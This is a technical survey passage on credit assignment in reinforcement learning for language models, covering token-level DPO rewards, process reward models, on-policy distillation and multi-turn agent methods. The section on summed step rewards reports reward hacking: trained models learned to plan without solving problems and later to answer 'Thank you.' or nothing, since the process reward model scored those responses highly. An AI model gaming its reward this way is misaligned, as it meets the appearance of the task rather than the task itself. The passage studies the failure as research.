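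This is weak evidence of credit assignment, and Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative. They planted both errors themselves, and each plainly contradicts the post. They do not report how often the model finds such errors, how often it marks harmless words, or how it handles the vaguer qualities that decide many comparisons, such as tone.

Other work gives reasons for doubt, though also from a single example. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined a preferred and a rejected response and found that DPO's token rewards were nearly uniform. DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, including an incorrect "13", but missed subtler differences between the responses.

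*Se-DPO* (2026) found that the ranking of tokens by reward size gradually approached its final order during training, but the top 20 percent of tokens early in training had limited overlap with the final top 20 percent. Under the paper's own method, which learns a separate credit for each token, the two groups shared 33.6 percent of their tokens, compared with the 20 percent expected from random selection. Which tokens appear most important therefore depends on when training stops.

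A less direct test used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and continues the most probable ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for a DPO policy, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate on summaries by 10 to 15 percent, but keeping more lowered the win rate and made responses much longer. The gain is consistent with useful token rewards, but it is hard to say how much they contributed without a comparison to the same search on a model that had not gone through DPO.

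### Reinforced token optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use these log-ratios as rewards for PPO. Their method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), first trains one model with DPO and then trains another with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \mathbf{1}[y_t=\text{end}]\;r(x,y)$$

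The first term is the DPO model's score for the token, the second is the usual KL penalty, and the third is an ordinary score for the whole response, which helps prevent very long or very short answers. The DPO terms add to the ordinary total reward, so RTO does not preserve it.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. They then changed where in the response they gave rewards to find out why RTO worked. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

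| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the end | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO and the variant that gives all the rewards at the end assign the same total reward to every response, so they optimize the same objective. Giving the rewards token by token raised the win rate by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. This is good evidence that redistributing rewards across tokens can improve training on its own.

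Subtracting the DPO total at the end makes the rewards add up to the ordinary score alone. The results stayed about the same, so the DPO model contributed mostly through the timing of the rewards. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less exact, because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion. Zhong and colleagues do not report a run with only the smaller model's score at the end.

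If PPO's critic had been accurate, the timing of the rewards would not have mattered, so the gain suggests that it was inaccurate, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found on mathematics problems. DPO's running total estimates how far the value has risen since the prompt, so RTO supplies part of what the critic would otherwise have to learn. RTO also matched the final performance of ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data, as one would expect from shaping.

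Zhong and colleagues prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only total scores may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. If it sees the true reward of each token, it can rule out every response that begins with a bad prefix. In their example, with two possible tokens and responses of length three, it needs at most four attempts instead of eight. But the proof assumes the learner is given the true token rewards, while RTO has to infer them from comparisons of whole responses. The theorem therefore shows that better feedback helps, but doesn't show that dividing existing feedback among tokens does.

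### Checking inferred credit by changing the text

None of these experiments directly tests whether the inferred credit is correct. One could test this by replacing a token with other tokens the model might have written, sampling continuations from each version, and comparing the change in average score with the credit that ABC, RED or DPO assigned. Better results after training are only indirect evidence, since even a uniform or noisy split of the credit can improve training.

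*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measures the effect of changing the text more simply, by masking a span of a mathematical solution and recording how far the probability of the answer falls. Chains of calculation were 11 times as common among the most critical spans as elsewhere, and 3.5 percent of spans were distractors that made the answer less likely. The researchers used these measurements to weight the tokens in DAPO, which otherwise gives every token in a response the same advantage. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points for models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and reversing the weights made it consistently worse.

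The gains are small, and importance in this sense differs from credit. Suppose a solution contains "3 × 4 = 12" and the answer depends on it. Masking the 12 may make the answer much less likely, but if the model nearly always writes 12 there, the token's advantage is close to zero. Attention weights are also closer to a measure of importance than of advantage.

Weighting the advantage also has a different effect from splitting the reward. *ARCA* (2026) gives a general form in which each token's update is the response's advantage times a weight, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A token with a weight of zero gets no update from that response, even if it caused the result. When potential-based shaping splits the reward instead, a token that receives no reward can still get full credit through the rewards that come after it.

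*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a model to score each step of a solution, then splits each step's reward among its tokens. Most of the gain came from this split rather than from the extra reward model. The split worked better when it used only the size of each token's estimated contribution and ignored its sign. This may be because the estimates are more accurate about which tokens were influential than about whether those tokens helped or hurt.

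A direct test would also have to account for noise, including the rounding differences that arise when a model reprocesses a prefix. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume these differences average out. Before attributing a small change in the score to a replaced token, researchers would need to feed the original prefix back in unchanged and measure how much the score varies.

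## Collecting feedback on parts of a response

Splitting one score among tokens adds no information about which tokens were responsible for it. In the Canberra example, people's comparisons could not determine the split, but a person who marks "Sydney" as false identifies which word is wrong.

Feedback on parts of a response can also change the goal of training. Suppose a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, so its final answer is right and its outcome reward is 1. Potential-based shaping cannot change that total, but a person who marks both mistakes can lower it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, makes a related distinction between methods that divide the credit for an outcome and work that supplies another signal alongside it.

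### Why people rarely label tokens

Labelling every token of a 300-token response would take 300 judgments, while comparing two responses takes one. Whether a token is good also often depends on what follows. A labeller who has read "The usual dose is 50" can't tell if 50 is right until they see whether the next word is "milligrams" or "grams". If they wait for the finished text, they judge only the continuation the model happened to write, while the token's advantage depends on the average over all the continuations it could have written. That average also depends on the model's abilities. In the earlier mathematics example, choosing method B was a mistake because the model got its calculation right only 30 percent of the time, and a labeller couldn't know that.

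Researchers have therefore asked people about larger units, and about faults that a reader can recognise on the page.

### Marking faults in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark the faulty spans in answers to factual questions. The answers came from T5-large, a small language model that was given passages containing the relevant facts. Two workers marking the same answer seldom agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause or sentence contained a fault. The researchers therefore trained their reward models, one for each kind of fault, at the level where workers agreed.

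| Fault | Unit that gets a reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

Each clause or sentence earns a reward of +1 if the reward model detects no fault in it and −1 otherwise, multiplied by the weight. PPO then trains the language model on the sum of these rewards. For comparison, the same workers ranked pairs of answers, and the researchers trained another model with ordinary RLHF. Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

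On 200 test questions, workers found fewer faults of both marked kinds in the answers of the model trained on marked faults than in those of the ordinary RLHF model. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5 percent of cases and the ordinary model's in 24.5 percent, with ties in the rest. A gap in overall preference this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the clear gains are in the faults that the workers had marked.

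It's hard to say how much of this came from knowing where the faults were, because clearer questions could have helped even if workers hadn't marked the locations. Workers agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better overall, and the reward models reflect this. The model for missing information picked the better answer in 70.9 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 57.2 percent for the model trained on overall preferences.

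With separate rewards, the designer must also decide how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false sentence, which a person comparing whole answers decides implicitly. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 tokens to 75, and the share of sentences their reward model classified as factual fell from 86 to 76 percent.

Their other experiment uses no new feedback, so it tests only the effect of where the reward is given. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with rewards from an existing toxicity classifier. One version got the classifier's score at the end of the response, and the other got the change in the score after each sentence. The second version redistributes the reward as RED does, but with a scorer that can judge unfinished text. The most toxic of four responses to each prompt had an average toxicity of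 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward per sentence.

### Process reward models

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, and a reader can often tell which step is wrong. A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step, whereas an *outcome reward model* is trained on whether the final answer was right.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter language model and school math problems from GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers labelled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

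They used the reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions and to train the language model to imitate the highest-scoring samples. Training with the process reward model treated each step as a separate task. The language model proposed 96 versions of the next step and was trained to imitate the one that scored best. As in TAMER, the credit for a step depended on the feedback for that step and not on later rewards.

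The table gives error rates in percent. Flawed reasoning means at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. All the models had first learned to imitate human-written solutions.

| Method | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Selection by outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Selection by process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Training and selection by outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
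| Training and selection by process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Step labels made little difference here, and the rates for flawed reasoning are noisy. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores for individual steps agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, which likely explains the small difference. Recognising wrong steps may be the easiest way to predict a wrong answer on school problems, though the researchers caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset. Rewarding correct final answers directly led to worse reasoning. Without human-written solutions to imitate, a model trained that way had flawed reasoning in 12.4 percent of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 5.5 percent when training used the outcome reward model's scores.

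In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more labels. They collected 800,000 labels from people, who marked steps as positive, negative or neutral in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. They mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance.

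Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. For a correct solution, the step labels therefore give the same information as the outcome, which is that every step is correct. For a wrong solution with ten steps, they also give the position of the first mistake, which adds at most 3.3 bits of information.

The system solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when the process reward model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions each, it solved 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them. The smaller models trained on step labels did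 better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

But these experiments never used the step scores for reinforcement learning. They show that a process reward model is good at choosing among the solutions of a fixed language model, whereas a policy in training keeps changing towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used step scores in PPO without human step labels. It had a language model finish the solution several times from each step, then labeled the step according to whether the final answers were correct. This estimates a step's value from sampled continuations, as VinePPO does, but *Math-Shepherd* also trains a network to predict the labels. The network can score new solutions with little compute, though its predictions may become outdated as the policy improves. PPO with these step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9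 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH.

### Correct so far or likely to succeed

A human step label records whether the steps so far are correct, while an automatic label computed from continuations estimates how often the model would reach the right answer from there. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes that the human label is 0 or 1 and the automatic one is a percentage.

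A correct step can have a low chance of success if it leads into algebra that the model always gets wrong. An arithmetic slip hardly lowers the chance if the model usually corrects it later. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, so the labels included some judgment of the step's prospects.

A step's credit is the change it makes in the chance of success, and *AutoPSV* (2024) uses that change to find errors. It trains a network on final answers to score unfinished solutions, and proves that the ideal score is the probability of eventually getting the right answer. It marks a mistake where the score falls by more than a set threshold.

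It matters whether training rewards each step for the expected final score or for the change in that score. Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps and is equally likely to start with method A or method B. Method A gives an approximate answer that scores 0.8. Method B is equally likely to give an exact answer that scores 1 or a worthless one that scores 0. The expected score is therefore 0.65 at the start, 0.8 after choosing A and 0.5 after choosing B.

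If each step earns the value it leads to, A earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the best solution with B earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so training would favour A. If each step earns the change in value, A earns 0.15 and the best solution with B earns −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the general result that rewarding each step with its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding it with the expected final score can make a worse policy look best.

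Correctness labels have no such guarantee. Zhang treats process reward models' scores as proxies unless researchers have checked them against continuations or actual changes to the text.

### How summed step rewards go wrong

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, so a response can get a higher total by including more steps that score well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on OpenAI's step labels and found that using it broke PPO-style training almost immediately. The reward model gave positive scores to opening steps that planned the solution and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything.

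Their remedy, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The table applies both rules to an invented solution, before any baseline.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| More planning | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
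| More planning | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong calculation | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The sum gives the opening positive credit even though the solution fails. Another planning step would raise that credit further under the sum, but not under PURE. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then adds up the results as usual, so the rest of the training code stays the same.

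Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems for kinds of feedback that don't sum step scores.

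| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores with PURE | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PURE, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores reached about the same final accuracy as training with checked answers, in roughly 30 percent of the training steps. The best result was 53.3, but most of its lead comes from one test set that appears to have only 40 problems, on which the model scored 82.5 percent instead of 60. On the other four sets, the three trained versions of that model average between 45.3 and 46.0.

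PURE delayed exploitation but did not end it. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model can still avoid a lower score by leaving out anything that might be wrong. In the invented solution, stopping after the planning would raise the worst score from −1 to +1. Every run that used step scores alone eventually failed this way, in one case at training step 270. The model began to answer problems with "Thank you." or with nothing, and the process reward model gave these responses high scores because it processes text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow. The table reports each run's best saved checkpoint, so it doesn't show these failures. Checking final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep training stable in the main experiments.

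*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that using a process reward model as the main reward is problematic, because a policy can exploit flaws in its scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scores with a program that checks whether each step's result has the declared type. This removes the learned scores that a policy could exploit, but a step whose result has the right type can still be the wrong step to take.

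### What step feedback is worth in theory

Step labels are expensive, and Jia and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, step feedback has no large statistical advantage over outcome feedback.

They assume a fixed collection of N trajectories, all from one policy. Each trajectory has H steps, every step has a true reward, and the learner sees only the total. The learner picks, from a finite set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) is its expected return under the learned rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

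$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where the sign ≲ leaves out constant factors. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that needs them.

C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by the same probability for the old policy. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the old policy makes ten random choices between two options, and the new one always makes the same ten choices. If the state records only how many choices have been made, each state-action pair the new policy visits is twice as likely as under the old policy, so C is 2. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole trajectories, which in this example is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

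The proof depends on different trajectories passing through the same state. Errors in the learned step rewards could cancel within one trajectory, but they can't keep cancelling when many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it.

In text, different beginnings never lead to the same prefix. If the state in the example contains all the earlier choices, the last state-action pair identifies the whole trajectory, and C is 1,024 as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure essentially reduces to the trajectory ratio when the context includes every earlier token. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee can weaken exponentially with response length, as can the standard guarantees for step feedback. The theorem is more informative about robots or board games than about language models.

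The theorem also leaves out much of what makes credit assignment hard in practice. It doesn't cover the computation needed to find the best reward function or learning from new responses as the policy changes. The factor H^{3/2} means the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy may grow with the cube of the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the total rewards are exact, whereas a reward model's scores are noisy. A version for human comparisons allows for random choices, but its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the total reward. And because the outcome is by definition the sum of the step rewards, step feedback can't represent a different goal, such as penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

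### On-policy distillation

A stronger language model can supply feedback on every token at little cost. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model imitates text written by a larger "teacher". *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, points out that the student would rarely produce such text on its own. *On-policy distillation* has the student write the response and the teacher score it. The credit for each token is

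$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the credit is +1.39. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the credit is −2.30. This is the per-token KL penalty from RLHF with the teacher in place of the starting model and β set to 1.

The teacher processes the response once and generates nothing. *Flash-OPD* (2026) notes that a token's score depends only on the text up to that token, so training can use the score before the response is finished.

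The method has become an ordinary part of training in 2026. According to *DIAL-OPD* (2026), recent open-source language models use the version that scores only the tokens the student wrote, which avoids storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The Miles system offers the method as an option and can combine it with a task reward by adding a multiple of the teacher's signal to each token's advantage. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies it to programming tasks with histories of more than 128,000 tokens, where a single outcome reward would have to cover a very large number of choices.

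On-policy distillation avoids the credit assignment problem by assuming that the teacher's preference for a token reflects the token's effect on the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues' result on DPO implies that this assumption is exactly true if the teacher is the best possible policy under a KL penalty that ties it to the current student.

A real teacher is a separate model with its own strengths and habits. In the example with methods A and B, suppose the teacher carries out both methods perfectly and therefore chooses between them evenly, as the student does. The choice of method B then gets zero credit, although it lowers this student's chance of success by 0.3. This does no lasting harm if the student can learn the teacher's calculations, but a student too small to learn them will keep choosing a method it can't carry out. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) describes the general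 limitation that the objective doesn't account for anything after the current token.

The teacher must also give sensible probabilities after text it would not have written, including text that already contains the student's mistakes. It usually has to split text into the same tokens as the student, though *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models that split text differently. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) chooses or mixes teachers at each prefix instead of assuming that one teacher is best throughout. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the training objective is also biased, because it penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for giving up some of the teacher's alternatives.

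Some disagreements between teacher and student are only about style. If the teacher assigns a higher probability to "thus" and the student writes "so", the student's word gets negative credit that has nothing to do with the answer. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish these disagreements from ones that affect the answer. The method samples several responses from the student, arranges them in a tree by their shared openings, and checks at each branch whether the teacher gives more probability than the student to the tokens that led to correct answers.

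## Credit across the turns of conversations and tool use

The methods described so far mostly assume that a language model writes its whole response without interruption. In a long conversation or a task with tools, the model works in *turns*, writing a message or a command and then waiting for a user, website or program to reply before it continues. The reward often comes only at the end. According to Zhang, typical tasks of this kind take 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

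Standard RLHF for chat avoids this problem by training on one message at a time. It treats everything before that message as a fixed prompt, including the model's own earlier messages. Those earlier messages get no credit for their later effects, and the user's next reply isn't used in training.

### What changes when something replies

Adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, but repeating a tool call may give a different result. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that fail, searches that return varying results, and prices that change during a task.

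When a tool's response is random, the credit an action deserves can differ from the change in value that follows it. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task before it sends a good search query. Three times in four, the search engine returns a useful page, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Otherwise it times out, and the chance drops to 20 percent. The query's advantage is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.15. In a single run, however, the value rises or falls by 0.3, so a timeout makes a good query look bad even if the critic's value estimates are exact.

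The prefix may also no longer contain the full state, because the text of a conversation leaves out whatever the user wants but has not mentioned. Two runs with identical text can therefore have different chances of success.

Restarting from an earlier point also becomes harder, because feeding the earlier text back to the model restores its input but does not cancel a purchase or unsend an email. Researchers can save and reload a simulated website, but they can't return a live website or a person to an earlier state.

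Across multiple turns, a training algorithm has to decide how much credit each turn deserves and then how to divide that credit among the turn's tokens. According to Zhang, *ArCHer* pioneered this hierarchical approach in early 2024. It learns a value for each complete message and uses these values to guide the policy that chooses the tokens.

### Preferences between whole conversations

Human feedback can also cover several turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) compares finished conversations instead of single messages. Its example is a chatbot that can answer a question immediately or ask the user for more details. A rater who sees only those two messages can't tell which is better, because that depends on the user's reply and on what the chatbot does with it.

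Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), trains a critic that predicts one value per turn. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the value of writing message y at turn h, after the conversation x so far, is

$$Q(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \text{new conversation})\,\big|\,x_h,y_h\big]$$

The new conversation starts from the beginning, not from turn h. Suppose a teacher has lectured for five turns to a student who learns by discussion. Comparing two possible sixth messages shows only which one continues the lesson better. Comparing the finished lesson with a completely new one can also show that lecturing was a poor way to start, so the early turns get negative credit.

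Lang and colleagues tested this in a simulation called Education Dialogue, in which one small language model plays a teacher and another plays a student whose preferred way of learning the teacher does not know at the start. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the preferences. They compared three ways to train the teacher: ordinary RLHF on single messages, RLHF with a reward model for whole conversations, and a variant of MTPO. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's, over 1,000 conversations.

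| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF against single-message RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant against whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

In another baseline, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from each of two possible messages and had the judge compare the results, so that feedback on a single message would reflect its later effects. According to a smaller judge model, RLHF with this feedback did no better than RLHF with direct judgments of the two messages, winning 48.5 percent of comparisons. It lost to whole-conversation RLHF in 59.2 percent. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date because they describe how the old policy would have continued. A critic that keeps learning during training can adjust as the policy changes.

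No people took part as students or judges, so the experiment shows only that the method can produce lessons that Gemini Ultra rates as good. In a second simulation, a model played a car dealer whose goal was to sell at the highest price. Reinforcement learning on the price averaged 58.4 on the paper's scale. MTPO did nearly as well, averaging 57.1, although it learned only from judgments of which of two sales went better.

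### Comparing actions from the same state

Credit can also be assigned to turns without a critic when several runs provide evidence about the same state. Agents often reach the same state of a simulated kitchen or the same page of search results, even when they have written different things along the way. Chess and CartPole also have this advantage, but single responses lack it because a long text prefix rarely occurs twice.

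*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this in a method called GiGPO. It samples several runs of the same task and gives each run an advantage as GRPO does. It then searches the runs for states that occur more than once, collects the actions that followed each of them, and compares the discounted returns from those actions onward. The credit for action a_t in run τ is

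$$A(a_t)=A^{E}(\tau)+\omega A^{S}(a_t)$$

where A^E is the advantage of the whole run, A^S is the result of the comparison at that state, and ω sets the balance between them. The comparison needs no critic and no extra runs. As *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, A^S is the return minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation.

Suppose an agent in a kitchen has to find an apple. It walks to the bedroom, comes back two turns later, opens the fridge and completes the task ten turns after that. GRPO gives walking to the bedroom and opening the fridge the same positive credit. With a discount of 0.95, the return is 0.95¹², or 0.54, from the first time the agent stood in the kitchen and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, from the second. GiGPO therefore gives more credit to opening the fridge than to walking to the bedroom. If no other run reached the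 same state, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into +1 for opening the fridge and −1 for walking to the bedroom.

The next table gives success rates in percent on three simulators. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, WebShop is a shopping website, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box onto a target. The Qwen2.5 rows for ALFWorld and WebShop come from the GiGPO paper. The Qwen3.5 rows come from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), and the Sokoban rows come from *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Both of these later papers used GiGPO as a baseline.

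| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| Sokoban, reward only for success | 28.7 | 63.8 |
| Sokoban, extra rewards during play | 60.9 | 47.7 |

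GiGPO's original gains are large, but it did worse than GRPO in two of the four later comparisons. Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so these results don't show that GiGPO fails on those tasks. Jung and colleagues point out the more basic limit that GiGPO can only compare actions at states that happen to recur.

The definition of "the same state" also matters. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping turns in which the agent received the same observation. Suppose a hallway looks the same whether or not the agent has a key. Agents with the key go to the door and succeed, while agents without it go back to search and often run out of time. Comparing their actions in the hallway makes searching look like a mistake, even though an agent without the key should search. A state description that includes what the agent is carrying avoids this error.

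### When the record cannot reveal the credit

In the hallway example, a better description of the state would fix the comparison. Zhang constructs a case in which no method can recover the credit from the recorded text, actions and results, however many runs it has.

The following version uses a shopping website. The site shows each visitor one of two layouts at random. The agent clicks "buy now" on layout 1 and "add to basket" on layout 2, and it always succeeds. The agent chose after looking at a screenshot, but the record contains only text, which is the same for both layouts. Two different worlds fit this record:

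| | "Buy now" works on | "Add to basket" works on | Average effect of choosing "buy now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Both layouts | Layout 2 only | +0.5 |
| World 2 | Layout 1 only | Both layouts | −0.5 |

Both worlds produce the same record, with identical text, each action taken half of the time, and success in every run. The credit for "buy now" is positive in one world and negative in the other, so its sign can't be inferred from the record.

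The proof is correct, but it applies only when the agent's choice depends on something the record leaves out. If the agent had chosen using only the recorded text, it would have clicked each button at the same rate on every layout, and the better button would have had the better average result. Ordinary policy-gradient training usually avoids the problem because the training program has the model's complete input. The danger is greater with logs from people or other systems, and with methods that compare runs using less information than the agent had, as in the hallway.

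Researchers can solve this problem by restoring the state before the action, including its hidden part. Zhang shows that if they try different actions from that same state and keep other conditions the same, the average difference in return is the correct credit for choosing one action over another. On the shopping site, they would reload the same layout and try the other button.

### Continuations from restored states

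Sampling continuations from every turn of a long task would take a great deal of compute, since each continuation can include dozens of further turns. Jung and colleagues use a language model to choose where to sample. Their method, PROVER, works with groups of eight runs in which some, but fewer than half, succeed. A judge model reads one successful run, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and picks up to four consecutive turns that may explain the success.

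PROVER sets the credit by sampling continuations rather than relying on the judge's opinion. It restores the simulator to the state just before the chosen turns and samples eight continuations, then does the same from the state just after them. If two of the first eight succeed and seven of the second eight do, the estimated advantage of those turns is 7/8 − 2/8, or about +0.63. When the estimate is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the model wrote in those turns. Otherwise, it leaves the GRPO advantage unchanged.

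Keeping only positive estimates introduces a bias. If the probability of success is 50 percent both before and after a segment, the estimate is still positive about 40 percent of the time by chance, and this useless segment receives an average bonus of about +0.10. Choosing the segment well limits the harm.

The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents.

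| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen segments | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

Sampling more complete runs instead gave almost no benefit (second row). The choice of segment mattered (third row). On SearchQA, only 19.5 percent of random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5 percent of the judge's choices. The judge didn't need to be especially capable, since using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge produced better policies than using the larger GPT-5.4 on all three tasks. PROVER made the policy generate 2 to 17 percent more text.

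FACTOR, the method in *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses continuations to train a critic instead. It restores two states from a run, samples four short continuations from each, and trains a small value network on the results. The credit for each action is its reward plus the change in predicted value. FACTOR replaces the prediction at the start of the run with the baseline b and sets the value at the end to zero, so the credits always add up to the whole run's advantage, G − b.

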